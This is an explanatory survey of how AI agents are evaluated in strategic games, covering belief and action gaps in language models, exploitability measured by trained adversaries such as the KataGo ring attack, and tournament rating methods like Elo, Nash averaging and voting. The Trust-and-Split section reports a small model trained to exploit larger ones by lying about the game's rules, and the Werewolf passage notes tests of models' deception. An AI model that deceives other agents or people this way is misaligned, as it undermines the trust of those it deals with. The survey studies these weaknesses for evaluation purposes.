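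The appendix compares payoffs only for GPT-5.4 mini. Acting on its own stated beliefs would have improved its payoff in 8.5% of games with two actions and 28.1% of games with three. The gap between its beliefs and its actions had nearly closed in two-action games, even without written reasoning, but was wider in three-action games. The study doesn't establish that reasoning models have such a gap.

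Other evidence suggests that models can act on a belief about an opponent once they have it. In *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025) told models how many steps ahead their opponent reasoned and checked whether they chose the best response. Most could do so even for opponents who reasoned many steps ahead, and reasoning models did better than others. In the game where players try to guess a fraction of the average guess, the errors came largely from arithmetic. Similarly, in GENSTRAT, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded almost perfectly to strategies they had read.

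Forming the right belief may be harder for such models. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They stopped its reasoning after each sentence and asked which of five strategies the opponent was using and what the model would do next. The answer about the opponent usually settled before the choice of action, which settled near the end of the reasoning.

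When the opponent always cooperated, reasoning raised the model's rate of identifying the opponent's strategy correctly from 2% to 88%, and the model learned to defect. Against tit-for-tat, the rate stayed near 50%, and the model's probability of cooperating, the best action, fell from 71% to 35%. In nearly 95% of the rounds where the model ended up misidentifying tit-for-tat, it had identified it correctly earlier in its reasoning. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because the model saw only the last ten rounds, and after a long run of mutual defection tit-for-tat looks the same as a player who always defects.

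### Testing beliefs and actions separately

An agent can hold a wrong belief or fail to act on a correct one, and either can happen without the other. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) measured both at every decision in five small zero-sum games, using three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters. After each action, they asked the model in a separate call how likely each possible hidden state was. They compared its answer with the probabilities that would be correct if the opponent played an equilibrium strategy, and checked whether its action was a best response to its stated belief.

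The models did poorly on both. Their stated beliefs were closer to the correct probabilities than a uniform guess, but further from them than the starting probabilities, which ignore everything that happened in the game. In the matches where a model's actions varied with the situation, Qwen's actions agreed with its stated beliefs 19 percentage points more often than chance, Mistral's 17 points more often, and OLMo's 4 points less often. The comparison is with chance because a random action was a best response more than a third of the time. The wording of the prompts may also explain some of the mismatch, since the question about beliefs described an unexploitable opponent and the request for an action didn't.

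Newer models can also fail to turn a correct diagnosis into a good decision, at least in longer tasks. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) had four models manage an importer's stock for 26 weeks, with hidden problems such as congested ports but no competitor. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 each named 84% to 88% of the problems, usually within a week. Their scores ranged from 0.62 to −0.23, on a scale where 0 is a fixed ordering rule that ignores all warning signs and 1 is a near-ideal policy with the same information as the models. The two models that scored below zero named the problems slightly faster than the other two.

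An agent that misjudges its opponent may need a better record of past play. If it estimates correctly but ignores the estimate, ordinary code could choose its action instead, as Lanctot and colleagues did with Chinchilla in rock-paper-scissors.

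## Training an opponent to beat the agent

An agent's exploitability is its shortfall against a best response. A match with GTO Wizard's program doesn't measure this, because the program never adapts to the agent. In GENSTRAT's small solved games, the top models lost little by failing to randomize, but calculating that loss required the exact equilibria. In a larger game, a tester can train an opponent to beat the agent and measure how much the opponent wins.

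### The exact calculation in limit poker

Researchers have carried out the exact calculation for two-player *limit* hold'em, a form of poker that people play competitively. Its rules fix the bet sizes and the number of raises, which leaves about 3 × 10^14 decision points. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes Cepheus, a program that computed its strategy by playing against itself for 68.5 days on 200 computers.

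To find a best response, a computer takes the agent's probabilities and works through the whole game. Wherever the opponent has to act, it picks the action that earns the most on average. Against Cepheus, this perfect opponent wins 0.000986 big blinds a hand, or about 0.1 bb/100. Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because a lifetime of play could not reliably reveal so small a loss. Someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years plays about 61 million hands. The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so luck can hide an average loss of up to

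$$1.64 \times \frac{5}{\sqrt{61{,}000{,}000}} \approx 0.001 \text{ big blinds a hand}$$

They also compared older programs' exploitability with what those programs lost to Cepheus. The table converts some of the results to bb/100.

| Program | Loss to a best response | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 26.7 | 2.25 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 44.1 | 1.89 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 13.5 | 1.08 |
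| Hyperborean 2011 | 10.6 | 0.80 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 3.7 | 0.92 |
| Cepheus | 0.1 | 0 |

Hyperborean 2009 lost slightly less to Cepheus than the 2008 version did, but it was far more exploitable. Its designers had solved the game in separate fragments, which improved its ordinary play but introduced weaknesses that Cepheus did not target. A best response would have won 23 times as much from it as Cepheus did.

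The exact calculation requires the agent's probabilities at every decision point. Cepheus stores them on disk, but a tester would have to prompt a language model trillions of times to collect them, which makes the exact method infeasible for language models even in limit poker.

### Freezing the agent

The alternative is to freeze the agent, so that it stops learning, and train an adversary against it. The adversary then faces an ordinary single-player problem, because the frozen agent acts as a fixed part of the game, like dice. Reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they lead to high rewards, can search for a strategy that does well against the agent. Timbers and colleagues call the resulting strategy an approximate best response.

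Let σ̂ be the strategy the adversary has learned. In a zero-sum game, it can't do better against the agent than a true best response does, so

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) \ge v^{*} - v(\pi, \hat{\sigma})$$

If the players swap seats and the game's value is zero, the right-hand side is the adversary's average winnings. If the adversary wins 5 bb/100, the agent is exploitable by at least that much, and possibly by far more.

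In two small games, Timbers and colleagues' neural-network adversaries won 86% to 97% of the most that any opponent could win against the agent. In games this small, a computer can calculate that maximum directly, which is much faster than training an adversary. In Leduc poker, training took 150 seconds and the exact calculation took 30 microseconds. But training also works in games such as Go, which are too large for the exact calculation.

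*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) describes an adversary for no-limit poker that needs no training. After each of the agent's bets, the adversary uses the agent's own betting probabilities to work out how likely each hand the agent could hold is. It then makes the bet that would earn the most if nobody bet again. This crude rule won at least 318 bb/100 from each of four competition programs, including the 2016 version of Slumbot. They would have lost only 75 bb/100 by folding every hand. Yet the top three programs in that year's competition had finished within 2.4 bb/100 of one another, which made them all look close to perfect.

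### KataGo and the ring of stones

The best-known trained adversary plays Go, in which players place stones on a board and capture the opponent's stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They could run its network on any position but could not see its weights.

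Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the computer scoring rules favoured the adversary. The researchers blocked this trick and trained again. The new adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

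This adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, after training with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It still lost to amateurs. KataGo had been in wide use since 2019, and the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Even strong ordinary opponents had no reason to build the positions that exposed it.

Go, like chess, doesn't require unpredictability, and KataGo's fault was a blunder in positions that rarely arise in normal play. A trained adversary can therefore steer the game towards expected-value mistakes that a fixed opponent would never expose, as well as uncover the frequency mistakes that the poker benchmark misses.

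KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary then lost all 50 games in one test, but after more training it won 47% of its games against the improved program. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined this defence and two others. In the table, "search" is the number of continuations the defender simulates before each move. KataGo is already superhuman with a search of 64.

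| Defence | Search | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different kind of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attacks in the table used some form of the ring. Another adversary used a new method, getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at a search of 512.

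The defences helped somewhat. One adversary trained from an early starting point beat the nine-round defender 81% of the time when the defender searched 512 continuations, but only 4% of the time when it searched 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, the research group's summary, reports that the 65% in the first row fell to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 continuations. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes few resources, but the attacker can train again.

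### Exploiting a language model

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to language models in a game the researchers designed, called Trust-and-Split. Two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each gets a private hand, which is rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values it at 1. Each player sends one message, and then both request a number of coins at the same time. If the requests add up to more than ten, they split the coins in proportion to their requests.

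The players earn the most in total if they tell the truth and let the winning hand take everything. Since each holds the winning hand about half the time, both do well over a match. Call a player generous if it asks for ten coins with the winning hand and none with the losing one, and greedy if it always asks for ten. The rules then give these points per round:

| Player and partner | With the winning hand | With the losing hand | Average |
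|---|---|---|---|
| Generous, with a generous partner | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Greedy, with a greedy partner | 50 | 5 | 27.5 |
| Greedy, with a generous partner | 100 | 5 | 52.5 |
| Generous, with a greedy partner | 50 | 0 | 25 |

The researchers trained the adversary, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct (7 billion parameters), only to increase its own points. It played against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI, at its low reasoning setting. The small model did badly at first, but after roughly 50 training steps it began to exploit the large one, and the gap kept widening.

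The opponent did this partly by lying about the rules. When it had scissors and GPT-OSS had rock, for example, it would claim that scissors beat rock, and that it therefore valued the coins more and GPT-OSS should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS went along with this. In one printed example, its reasoning covered the arithmetic but not the possibility that the other player was lying. The same method worked against GPT-5 nano after about 150 steps, though the researchers ran that experiment only once.

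Both victims were small or old by current standards, and both used low reasoning effort. A model that checked which hand wins would probably not fall for this lie. The paper reports no runs at higher reasoning effort, so it isn't clear how much of the weakness would remain.

Trust-and-Split is also a general-sum game, so, unlike in two-player poker, the adversary's gain need not equal the agent's loss. If a player with the losing hand lies to persuade its partner to ask for nothing, the liar gains 10 points compared with honest play and the partner loses 100. The adversary's points are still a lower bound on what a selfish opponent could earn, but they are a poor guide to how much the agent could lose, so a tester has to report both players' points. Even then, an opponent trained to minimize the agent's points might do more damage than one trained to maximize its own.

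### Why cooperation became the best response

Piche and colleagues also trained agents that were harder to exploit. Ordinary reinforcement learning had made models from several families greedy, and two greedy agents earned only 27.5 points a round each. Agents trained to maximize the two players' total points became generous. They earned 49.9 with each other but only 17.5 against greedy agents, which earned 50.6.

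Their solution was Advantage Alignment, an existing method that they adapted to language models. In reinforcement learning, an action's advantage is how much better things went after it than they did on average in comparable games. Ordinary training strengthens actions in proportion to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment adds a term that depends on the other player's advantage:

$$\text{weight}_t = A_t + \beta\gamma\, A'_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A_k$$

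*A*ₜ is the agent's advantage in round *t*, and *A*′ₜ is the other player's. The sum covers the agent's advantages in earlier rounds, and γ, a number slightly below 1, gives older rounds less weight. β sets the strength of the extra term.

Suppose giving up some coins has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +1 for its partner. With the settings for this game (β = 2 and γ = 0.96), the weight is −1 + 1.92*S*, where *S* is the sum over earlier rounds. If the agent has done well so far (*S* = 1), the weight is +0.92, so training makes the generous act more likely. If the agent has done badly (*S* = −1), the weight is −2.92, so training makes it less likely. The agent learns something like tit-for-tat. Against greedy players, these agents earned 26.2 points, while their opponents earned 30.0.

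The researchers then froze these agents and trained new adversaries against them. Over eight runs, the adversaries learned to cooperate, because greed can lose more points than it gains. A greedy request with the losing hand earns 5 extra points, but if the partner retaliates in the next round, the greedy player's average for that round falls from 50 to 27.5 or less.

There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs produced greedy agents. The method has worked only with Qwen-2.5, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3, broke down in training. Cooperation also can't be the exact best response in every round. Nobody can retaliate after the tenth and final round, so a perfect adversary that knew the match was ending would ask for everything. This would gain it at most 5 points over the whole match, and the training may have been too noisy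 to find such a small improvement.

### Tracking an agent as it learns

Researchers can also use trained adversaries to measure an agent's progress. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) built Solly, an agent for a small version of Liar's Poker. Each player holds three digits from 1 to 3, and players take turns making higher bids on how many times a digit appears across all hands. When everyone else challenges a bid, the bidder can raise it once or let it stand. The final bidder then wins one unit from each opponent if the bid is correct and pays one to each if it isn't.

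The researchers froze Solly at different stages of its training and trained adversaries against each version. In the three-player game, one adversary faced two copies of Solly. It won about 1.0 unit a round, out of a possible 2, against an early version and about 0.25 against later ones. Solly had become harder to exploit, though 0.25 units a round is still a large loss. An adversary with a network four times as large did no better, which makes it less likely that the adversaries' size was limiting their winnings.

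In the two-player game, Solly beat GPT-4.1 by 19 units per 100 hands and OpenAI's o3 by 9, but lost by 12 to an adversary trained to beat it. The researchers didn't train adversaries against the language models. Both models bid by calculating probabilities, generally as if nobody was bluffing, so they might well have been easier to exploit than Solly.

### When the adversary fails

An adversary that beats the agent has found a real weakness, but one that loses may have faced a strong agent or may just be a poor adversary. In Lisý and Bowling's tests, an adversary that could bet only the size of the pot or all its chips lost 54 big blinds per 100 hands to one poker program. When the adversary could choose from 56 bet sizes and bet only in the last two rounds, it won 240 big blinds per 100 hands from the same program.

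Training can fail in less obvious ways. Timbers and colleagues trained an adversary that beat an early version of a chess program but never learned to beat later ones. They think it lost every game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. In the nine rounds of attack and defence at Go, three defenders looked unusually robust. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the adversaries had got stuck during training, because the final adversary beat those defenders too. Outside games, *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that attackers trained against a language model can settle on a narrow class of attacks.

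A tester can reduce this problem by first trying the adversary on an agent with a known weakness. A poker player who always calls loses about 50 big blinds a hand to a best response. Lisý and Bowling's adversary won only 34 when it could bet from the start, because it bet too early, but won 49 when it had to wait until the third round of betting. It also helps to train the adversary on easier opponents first, as Wang and colleagues did with older, weaker versions of KataGo. Timbers and colleagues suggest reporting how much training an exploit takes, which would also distinguish a program with one obscure flaw from one that loses to everybody. A failure to find an exploit is hard to interpret unless the report says how much training the adversary had, such as 2,000 GPU-days.

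### Cost and access

The ring attack on KataGo took 2,223 GPU-days, and the nine-round defence used 18 times as much computation for attacking as for defending. Attacks on language models in short games have needed much less. Each run against GPT-OSS took about 56 hours on one GPU, and the run against GPT-5 nano took about the same GPU time plus $300 in fees. Some methods avoid training, such as Lisý and Bowling's poker adversary or the search for difficult game situations in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025). A tester still has to repeat the work whenever the model, its prompt or its tools change.

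The adversary's winnings can overstate the practical danger, because a real competitor seldom gets to play thousands of games against a frozen copy of its rival. A business negotiating with another company's agent may meet it only a few times, and the agent may keep notes and adapt.

But many agents run on the same few commercial models, and anyone can pay to practise against those, as Piche and colleagues did with GPT-5 nano. A rival would still have to guess the prompt and tools around the model, and an attack trained against one system may work badly against another. The adversary trained against KataGo won only 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 4% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. But one of Wang's co-authors, a strong player, studied the adversary's games and then used the ring himself, without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked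 KataGo bot that other people were running online.

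## Ranking models by tournament

Testers have to train a new adversary for every agent, which is expensive. A tournament avoids this by having the agents play one another. Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's site for data-science competitions, have run a tournament for language models called Kaggle Game Arena since August 2025.

The launch announcement, *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, explains why Google chose games. Models can memorize the answers to fixed question sets, and scores on them get close to the maximum. Having people vote on answers avoids both problems but is subjective. A game has a clear result, and it gets harder as the opponents improve. Google makes one of the competing model families, but it publishes the code for the games and for connecting the models to them, so outsiders can check the rules.

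### Chess, poker and Werewolf

The first ranking was in chess. According to the organizers, quoted by Chessdom, the models received the game as text, had no tools and no check on their moves, and played at least 40 matches per pair. The announcement had promised more than a hundred. The ranking came from this round-robin tournament, not from a smaller public knockout among eight models, which OpenAI's o3 won.

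Game Arena added poker and Werewolf in February 2026. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, explains that most real decisions, unlike those in chess, involve missing information. A match of two-player hold'em lasts 100 hands, and the models then swap seats and replay the same deals. In Werewolf, villagers talk and vote to find the werewolves hidden among them. A model has to play both roles, so the game tests whether it can deceive others and detect deception. On 22 January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in Werewolf.

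By November 2026, Game Arena had a combined ranking of 39 models over ten games, which include chess and poker but not Werewolf. It no longer plays every pair equally often. Plomecka and colleagues describe a scheduler that requests fewer matches between two models once the estimated confidence that one is better than the other passes 95%. Pairs with nearly equal ratings used 96% of their allotted matches, while pairs with very unequal ratings used about 16%. This cut the cost from an estimated $3.8 million to $1.4 million. Poker accounted for nearly three quarters of the spending, at about $35 a match.

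The table shows the ratings of some of the models. The poker results run to 8 October 2026 and the others to 11 November.

| Model | All games | Chess | Poker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 | 1,648 | n/a |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361 | 1,372 | n/a |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 | 1,315 | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 313 | 1,437 | 439 |
| GPT-5.5 | 284 | 1,245 | 412 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 266 | 1,459 | 353 |
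| Claude Fable 5.1 | 232 | 763 | 379 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 222 | 1,134 | 417 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 201 | 1,343 | 0 |

Gemini 4 Carbon leads clearly in chess and overall. GPT-6 Astra has the highest poker rating, but its interval overlaps GPT-5.6 Sol's. The top three models overall have no poker results, so the combined ranking partly compares models that played different games.

### What a rating assumes

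These ratings use the scale that Arpad Elo devised for chess players. If two players have ratings *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ, the formula predicts that the first beats the second with probability

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}$$

A model's expected score against another depends only on the difference between their ratings. Equal ratings mean even chances, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. In chess, Gemini 4 Carbon leads the second-placed model by 188 points, so it should score about 75% against it. GPT-6 Astra's lead in poker is only 22 points, which implies a score of about 53%. Game Arena sets the lowest-rated model in each individual game to zero, so a chess rating of 1,648 there doesn't predict how the model would do against a human player rated 1,648.

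Chess federations adjust a player's rating after each event. Game Arena instead fits all the results at once with a Bradley-Terry model, which uses the same formula. It chooses ratings so that each AI model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, counting a draw as half a win. If every pair plays equally often, this ranks the AI models by total wins. In poker, a match counts as a win or a loss regardless of how many chips changed hands.

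The formula assumes that a single number describes each player, so odds multiply. If A beats B three times as often as it loses, and B does the same against C, then under the formula A must beat C nine times as often as it loses. Real players may not fit this pattern, because A may have a style that troubles B but not C.

The combined rating also covers ten different games, and a model can be strong at one and weak at another. Gemini 3.5 Flash is sixth of 39 models at chess and last of 28 at poker. Gemini 4 Carbon is first at chess, checkers, Four in a Row and Lines of Action (a game in which players try to join all their pieces into one group), but last at Dots and Boxes. In the first combined ranking, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same rating, but Sol won 118 of their 200 poker matches and Opus was better at most of the board games.

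When a single number fits a model's results badly, its rating depends on which matches the organizers schedule. Plomecka and colleagues simulated removing each model and entering it again as a newcomer. The top three models were then rated 61 to 71 points lower, because the simulated scheduler gave them a larger share of close matches than they had played in the real tournament. That drop is about as large as Gemini 4 Carbon's 63-point lead over the second-placed model. The order of the models is more stable than their ratings. Under six other ways of combining the games, at least four of the top five models stayed in the top five.

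### Cycles and copies

If one agent always plays rock, another always plays paper, and a third always plays scissors, they beat one another in a cycle and have no true order. A Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same rating and predicts that each agent has a 50% chance of winning any match, even though the winner is certain.

A rating can also miss an order that does exist. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which three agents, A, B and C, compete in five events. C finishes above A in three events and above B in three, so it beats each of them more often than it loses. A finishes above B in four. A and C have therefore each won six of their ten comparisons, and Elo rates them equal.

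Copies cause a different problem, because a rating depends on who else enters. Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss −1. With one rock, one paper and one scissors, every agent averages zero against the others. Now a second rock enters:

- Paper beats both rocks and loses to scissors, so it averages (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or one third.
- Scissors loses to both rocks and beats paper, so it averages minus one third.
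- Each rock ties with the other, loses to paper and beats scissors, so it still averages zero.

No player has become better or worse at the game, but paper now leads. A Bradley-Terry fit would rate paper 92 points above the rocks and 183 above scissors. It would therefore predict that paper beats scissors 74% of the time, although paper always loses to scissors.

Copies of an agent can distort ratings even without a cycle. Lanctot and colleagues describe an agent A that beats B 55% of the time and C 90% of the time, while B beats C 52% of the time. If all three play equally often, the best fit predicts that A beats C 78% of the time, already below the actual 90%. With ten copies of B in the tournament, the prediction drops to about 63%, because A's narrow edge over B now carries more weight in the fit.

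Real tournaments contain many near-copies. Companies enter several versions of the same model, and the 39 models in Game Arena come from only four companies. Games can also be similar. Half of Game Arena's ten games are board games in which both players see everything, and experts gave all five at least 4 out of 5 for how much planning they require. The combined rating weights each game equally, so a model that plans well gets credit for it several times. But these games aren't exact copies, as Gemini 4 Carbon's result at Dots and Boxes shows.

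### Nash averaging

In 2018, David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging, which rates agents against a Nash equilibrium instead of against every entrant. It starts from a table of how each agent does against every other. The table defines a game in which two imaginary players each pick an agent and receive that agent's result against the other player's pick. The method finds the equilibrium of this game, which is usually a mixture of agents. If there are several equilibria, it uses the one that spreads probability most evenly across the agents. An agent's rating is its average result against this equilibrium.

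With one rock, one paper and one scissors, the mixture gives each a third, and all three have a rating of zero. When the second rock enters, the two rocks share a third between them. Paper's rating is now 1/6 + 1/6 − 1/3, which is still zero, and the other ratings don't change either. The method can also rate agents on tasks, with one player picking an agent and the other picking the task on which that agent will do worst.

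Lanctot and colleagues raise three objections. The scores from different tasks have to be comparable, which is hard to arrange for, say, chess wins and poker chips. The mixture may contain only a few of the tasks, so the method ignores most of the data. And the ratings can change a lot when a new agent enters. For example, if a newcomer beats each of rock, paper and scissors 60% of the time, the equilibrium consists of the newcomer alone. The method then rates every other agent only by its results against the newcomer. An agent that often beats weak opponents gets no credit for that, even if it will mostly meet weak opponents in practice.

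### Equilibrium ratings and Werewolf

Nash averaging also works only for two-player zero-sum games, where all equilibria give the same payoffs. Other games can have several equilibria with different payoffs, and the ratings depend on which one the method uses. For example, driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, and a driver who keeps left gets a high rating under the first and a low one under the second.

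Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, extended the idea to a three-player game that ranks chatbots on prompts that users submit. One player picks a prompt, and two others, the "king" and the "rebel", each pick a model to answer it. The king and the rebel each earn points when a judge prefers their model's answer. The rebel also loses a point whenever it picks the same model as the king. The prompt player earns points when the two answers differ in quality, which rewards choosing prompts that separate good models.

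At an equilibrium *x* of this game, a model's rating is what the king would gain by always picking that model:

$$\text{rating}(a) = u_{\text{king}}(a, x_{\text{others}}) - u_{\text{king}}(x)$$

Here *u* is the king's average payoff. Because *x* is an equilibrium, the best possible rating is zero, and weaker models have negative ratings.

The method selects one equilibrium by starting with every player spreading its choices evenly and then moving gradually towards an equilibrium. Copies of an option skew this starting point. With one copy each of A and B, an even spread gives each 50%, but with one copy of A and nine of B, it gives B 90%. Liu and colleagues therefore use a measure of evenness that counts options leading to the same results as one option.

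They tested the method on 17 models and 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Its Elo rank had fallen sharply after 250 additions, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ranking even after 500. Because Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge, the researchers warn that it may have favoured its own answers. But the test was whether copies change the ranking, and a biased judge doesn't affect that. The guarantee covers only exact copies, and the ranking changed gradually when near-copies were added.

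Game Arena's Werewolf table also ranks models by an "Equilibrium Rating". Kelly doesn't explain the calculation, but Siqi Liu, Ian Gemp and Marc Lanctot worked on both the rating method and Game Arena, so the Equilibrium Rating is probably related to that method. Such a method would suit Werewolf better than Elo would, because a model's result depends on its role and teammates as well as its opponents.

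### Deviation ratings

Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, found a way to avoid choosing an equilibrium at all. Their method works for any number of players and doesn't require the game to be zero-sum. It imagines a referee who draws a strategy for every player at once, from known probabilities. If no player could do better on average by ignoring the referee and always using one strategy, the referee's probabilities form a coarse correlated equilibrium. A strategy's rating is what a player would gain by ignoring the referee and using that strategy:

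$$r(a') = \sum_{a} \sigma(a)\,\big[\,G(a', a_{\text{others}}) - G(a)\,\big]$$

σ(*a*) is the probability that the referee draws the combination *a*, and *G* is the player's payoff. The calculation then runs in rounds:

1. Find the probabilities σ that make the largest of these gains as small as possible.
2. Fix the ratings of the strategies that have this largest gain.
3. Repeat with the remaining strategies until each one has a rating.

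Suppose two drivers each earn 1 if they keep to the same side of the road and 0 if they don't. If the referee always says "left", a driver gains nothing by always keeping left, so the largest gain is 0. If the referee tosses a coin and sends both drivers to the same side, each earns 1, while a driver who ignores the coin and always keeps left earns 1/2 on average. The gain from always keeping to either side is therefore −1/2, and no other way of instructing the drivers makes the largest gain smaller. Left and right both get a rating of −1/2, so the method doesn't favor either equilibrium.

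A copy of a strategy has the same gain as the original, so adding it doesn't change any ratings. The ratings are also unique, even when several sets of probabilities lead to them, and standard optimization software can find them. Marris and colleagues point out that there is no general measure of how good a rating method is. They support their method by proving that it has certain properties, and whether it's better than Elo depends on whether a tester needs those properties.

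### Ranking by votes

Lanctot and colleagues instead treat an evaluation as an election. Each task is a voter that ranks the agents, and a voting rule combines the rankings. The rankings only record which agents did better on each task, so chess wins and poker chips don't need a common scale.

They look for three properties in a voting rule. An agent that beats every other agent head to head should win. An agent that wins on two separate sets of tasks should also win when the sets are combined. Adding near-copies of an agent shouldn't change the outcome. Of the nine rules they compared, only one, called maximal lotteries, has all three.

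Maximal lotteries uses a table of margins. One agent's margin over another is the number of tasks on which it did better minus the number on which it did worse. As in Nash averaging, two imaginary players each pick an agent, and each player's payoff is their agent's margin over the other's. The agents that appear in the equilibrium are the winners. To get a full ranking, the researchers remove the winners and repeat the calculation. In the example with five events, C beats both A and B by a margin of one, so C wins alone. Rock, paper and scissors would share first place, which shows that they form a cycle.

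The method ignores how much better one agent did than another on a task, which Marris and colleagues consider the main disadvantage of voting. This could matter a lot in poker, where a model that wins slightly more often than it loses can still lose money.

### Copies and the weight of a task

The methods also differ in how they treat copied tasks. Nash averaging, equilibrium ratings and deviation ratings ignore copies, while voting counts each one as another vote. Lanctot and colleagues defend counting copies because it lets a tester decide how much each task matters. A company that cares far more about negotiation than auctions could include ten copies of a negotiation task and one auction, or give negotiation ten times the weight. Adding copies has no effect if the method ignores them.

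Liu and colleagues reply that ignoring copied agents but not copied tasks isn't enough on a platform where anyone can submit prompts, because the number of similar prompts reflects who submitted them. Somebody could also flood the platform with prompts that suit a particular model. Marris and colleagues add that a method that ignores copies lets testers include all the available data without first removing duplicates. All three papers come from Google DeepMind, and Lanctot is an author of each, so the disagreement is more about which situation to design for than a dispute between camps.

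Each argument seems right for its own situation. The number of tasks of each kind is a poor guide to their importance when strangers supply them, but it may be deliberate when a tester has chosen the tasks to match an agent's job, and a method that ignores it then loses useful information. A tester can also rate the agent separately on each kind of task and weight the results openly, which makes it easier for others to disagree with the weights.

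### Different winners from the same games

*ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) shows how much the method of counting results can matter in a large tournament of trained agents. The agents played Exploding Kittens, a two-player card game in which a player who draws the exploding kitten without a card to defuse it loses. Kumar trained them in ten runs with five recipes and evaluated them over 1.33 million games. In the main round robin, 50 agents each played 500 games against every other agent. The top 20 then met in a playoff, with 2,000 games per pair.

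The table compares the best agent from recipe A, which learned from several different teachers, with the best from recipe B, whose teachers were all versions of one agent.

| | Games won | Rank by rating | Opponents beaten | Rank by opponents beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, 50 agents | 58.5% | 1 | 38 of 49 | 8 |
| Agent B, 50 agents | 57.0% | 2 | 47 of 49 | 1 |
| Agent A, 20 agents | 53.9% | 2 | 8 of 19 | 9 |
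| Agent B, 20 agents | 54.5% | 1 | 19 of 19 | 1 |

In the round robin, agent A won the most games, but agent B beat the most opponents. Agent A won 76% of its games against its easiest opponent and 37% against its hardest, while agent B's win rates ranged from 49% to 70%. In the playoff, agent B came first on both measures. It beat every opponent there, so Nash averaging and maximal lotteries would also have put it first.

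Total wins are the right measure if the agent will meet a random selection of opponents and every game is worth the same. If a rival can study several agents and choose which one to play, agent A's 37% matters more than its average.

Cycles were also common. In the round robin, 15% of the trios among the top 20 agents beat one another in a circle. If every matchup were a coin toss, the figure would be 25%. Some cycles may be due to luck, because many of the agents were almost equally strong. But in 26 of the 190 pairs, the lower-rated agent beat the other by a statistically significant margin, and luck alone would rarely produce so many.

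The 20 playoff agents also played two open-weight language models, which had the same information in text form. Qwen3-30B-A3B won 10.5% of these games and Gemma-4-31B won 13.3%. One of the strongest moves is to answer an attack with another attack, which passes all the extra turns back to the opponent and adds two more. The trained agents did this in 32% of their attacks, Gemma in 4% and Qwen in less than 1%. It isn't surprising that the trained agents won, since each had practised for at least 250,000 games, but the language models' failure to use a rule stated in their prompt is a more specific weakness.

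An agent's rank in the playoff barely predicted how well it did against the language models (a correlation of −0.12). Three agents that had practised mostly against fixed opponents, instead of earlier versions of themselves, finished 16th, 17th and 20th in the playoff but had the three best records against the language models. Ananda Kumar trained each recipe from only one random starting point, so the recipe may not explain these results. He recommends reporting a rating, the number of opponents beaten and the results against outsiders, and stating which of these any claim about the best agent is based on.

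## Games with several players and talk

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the value of the game, and an opponent's mistake can't hurt that player. Neither is true with three players. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game called Odd One Out. Three players each choose heads or tails, and a player whose choice differs from the other two wins one point. If all three match, they share the point.

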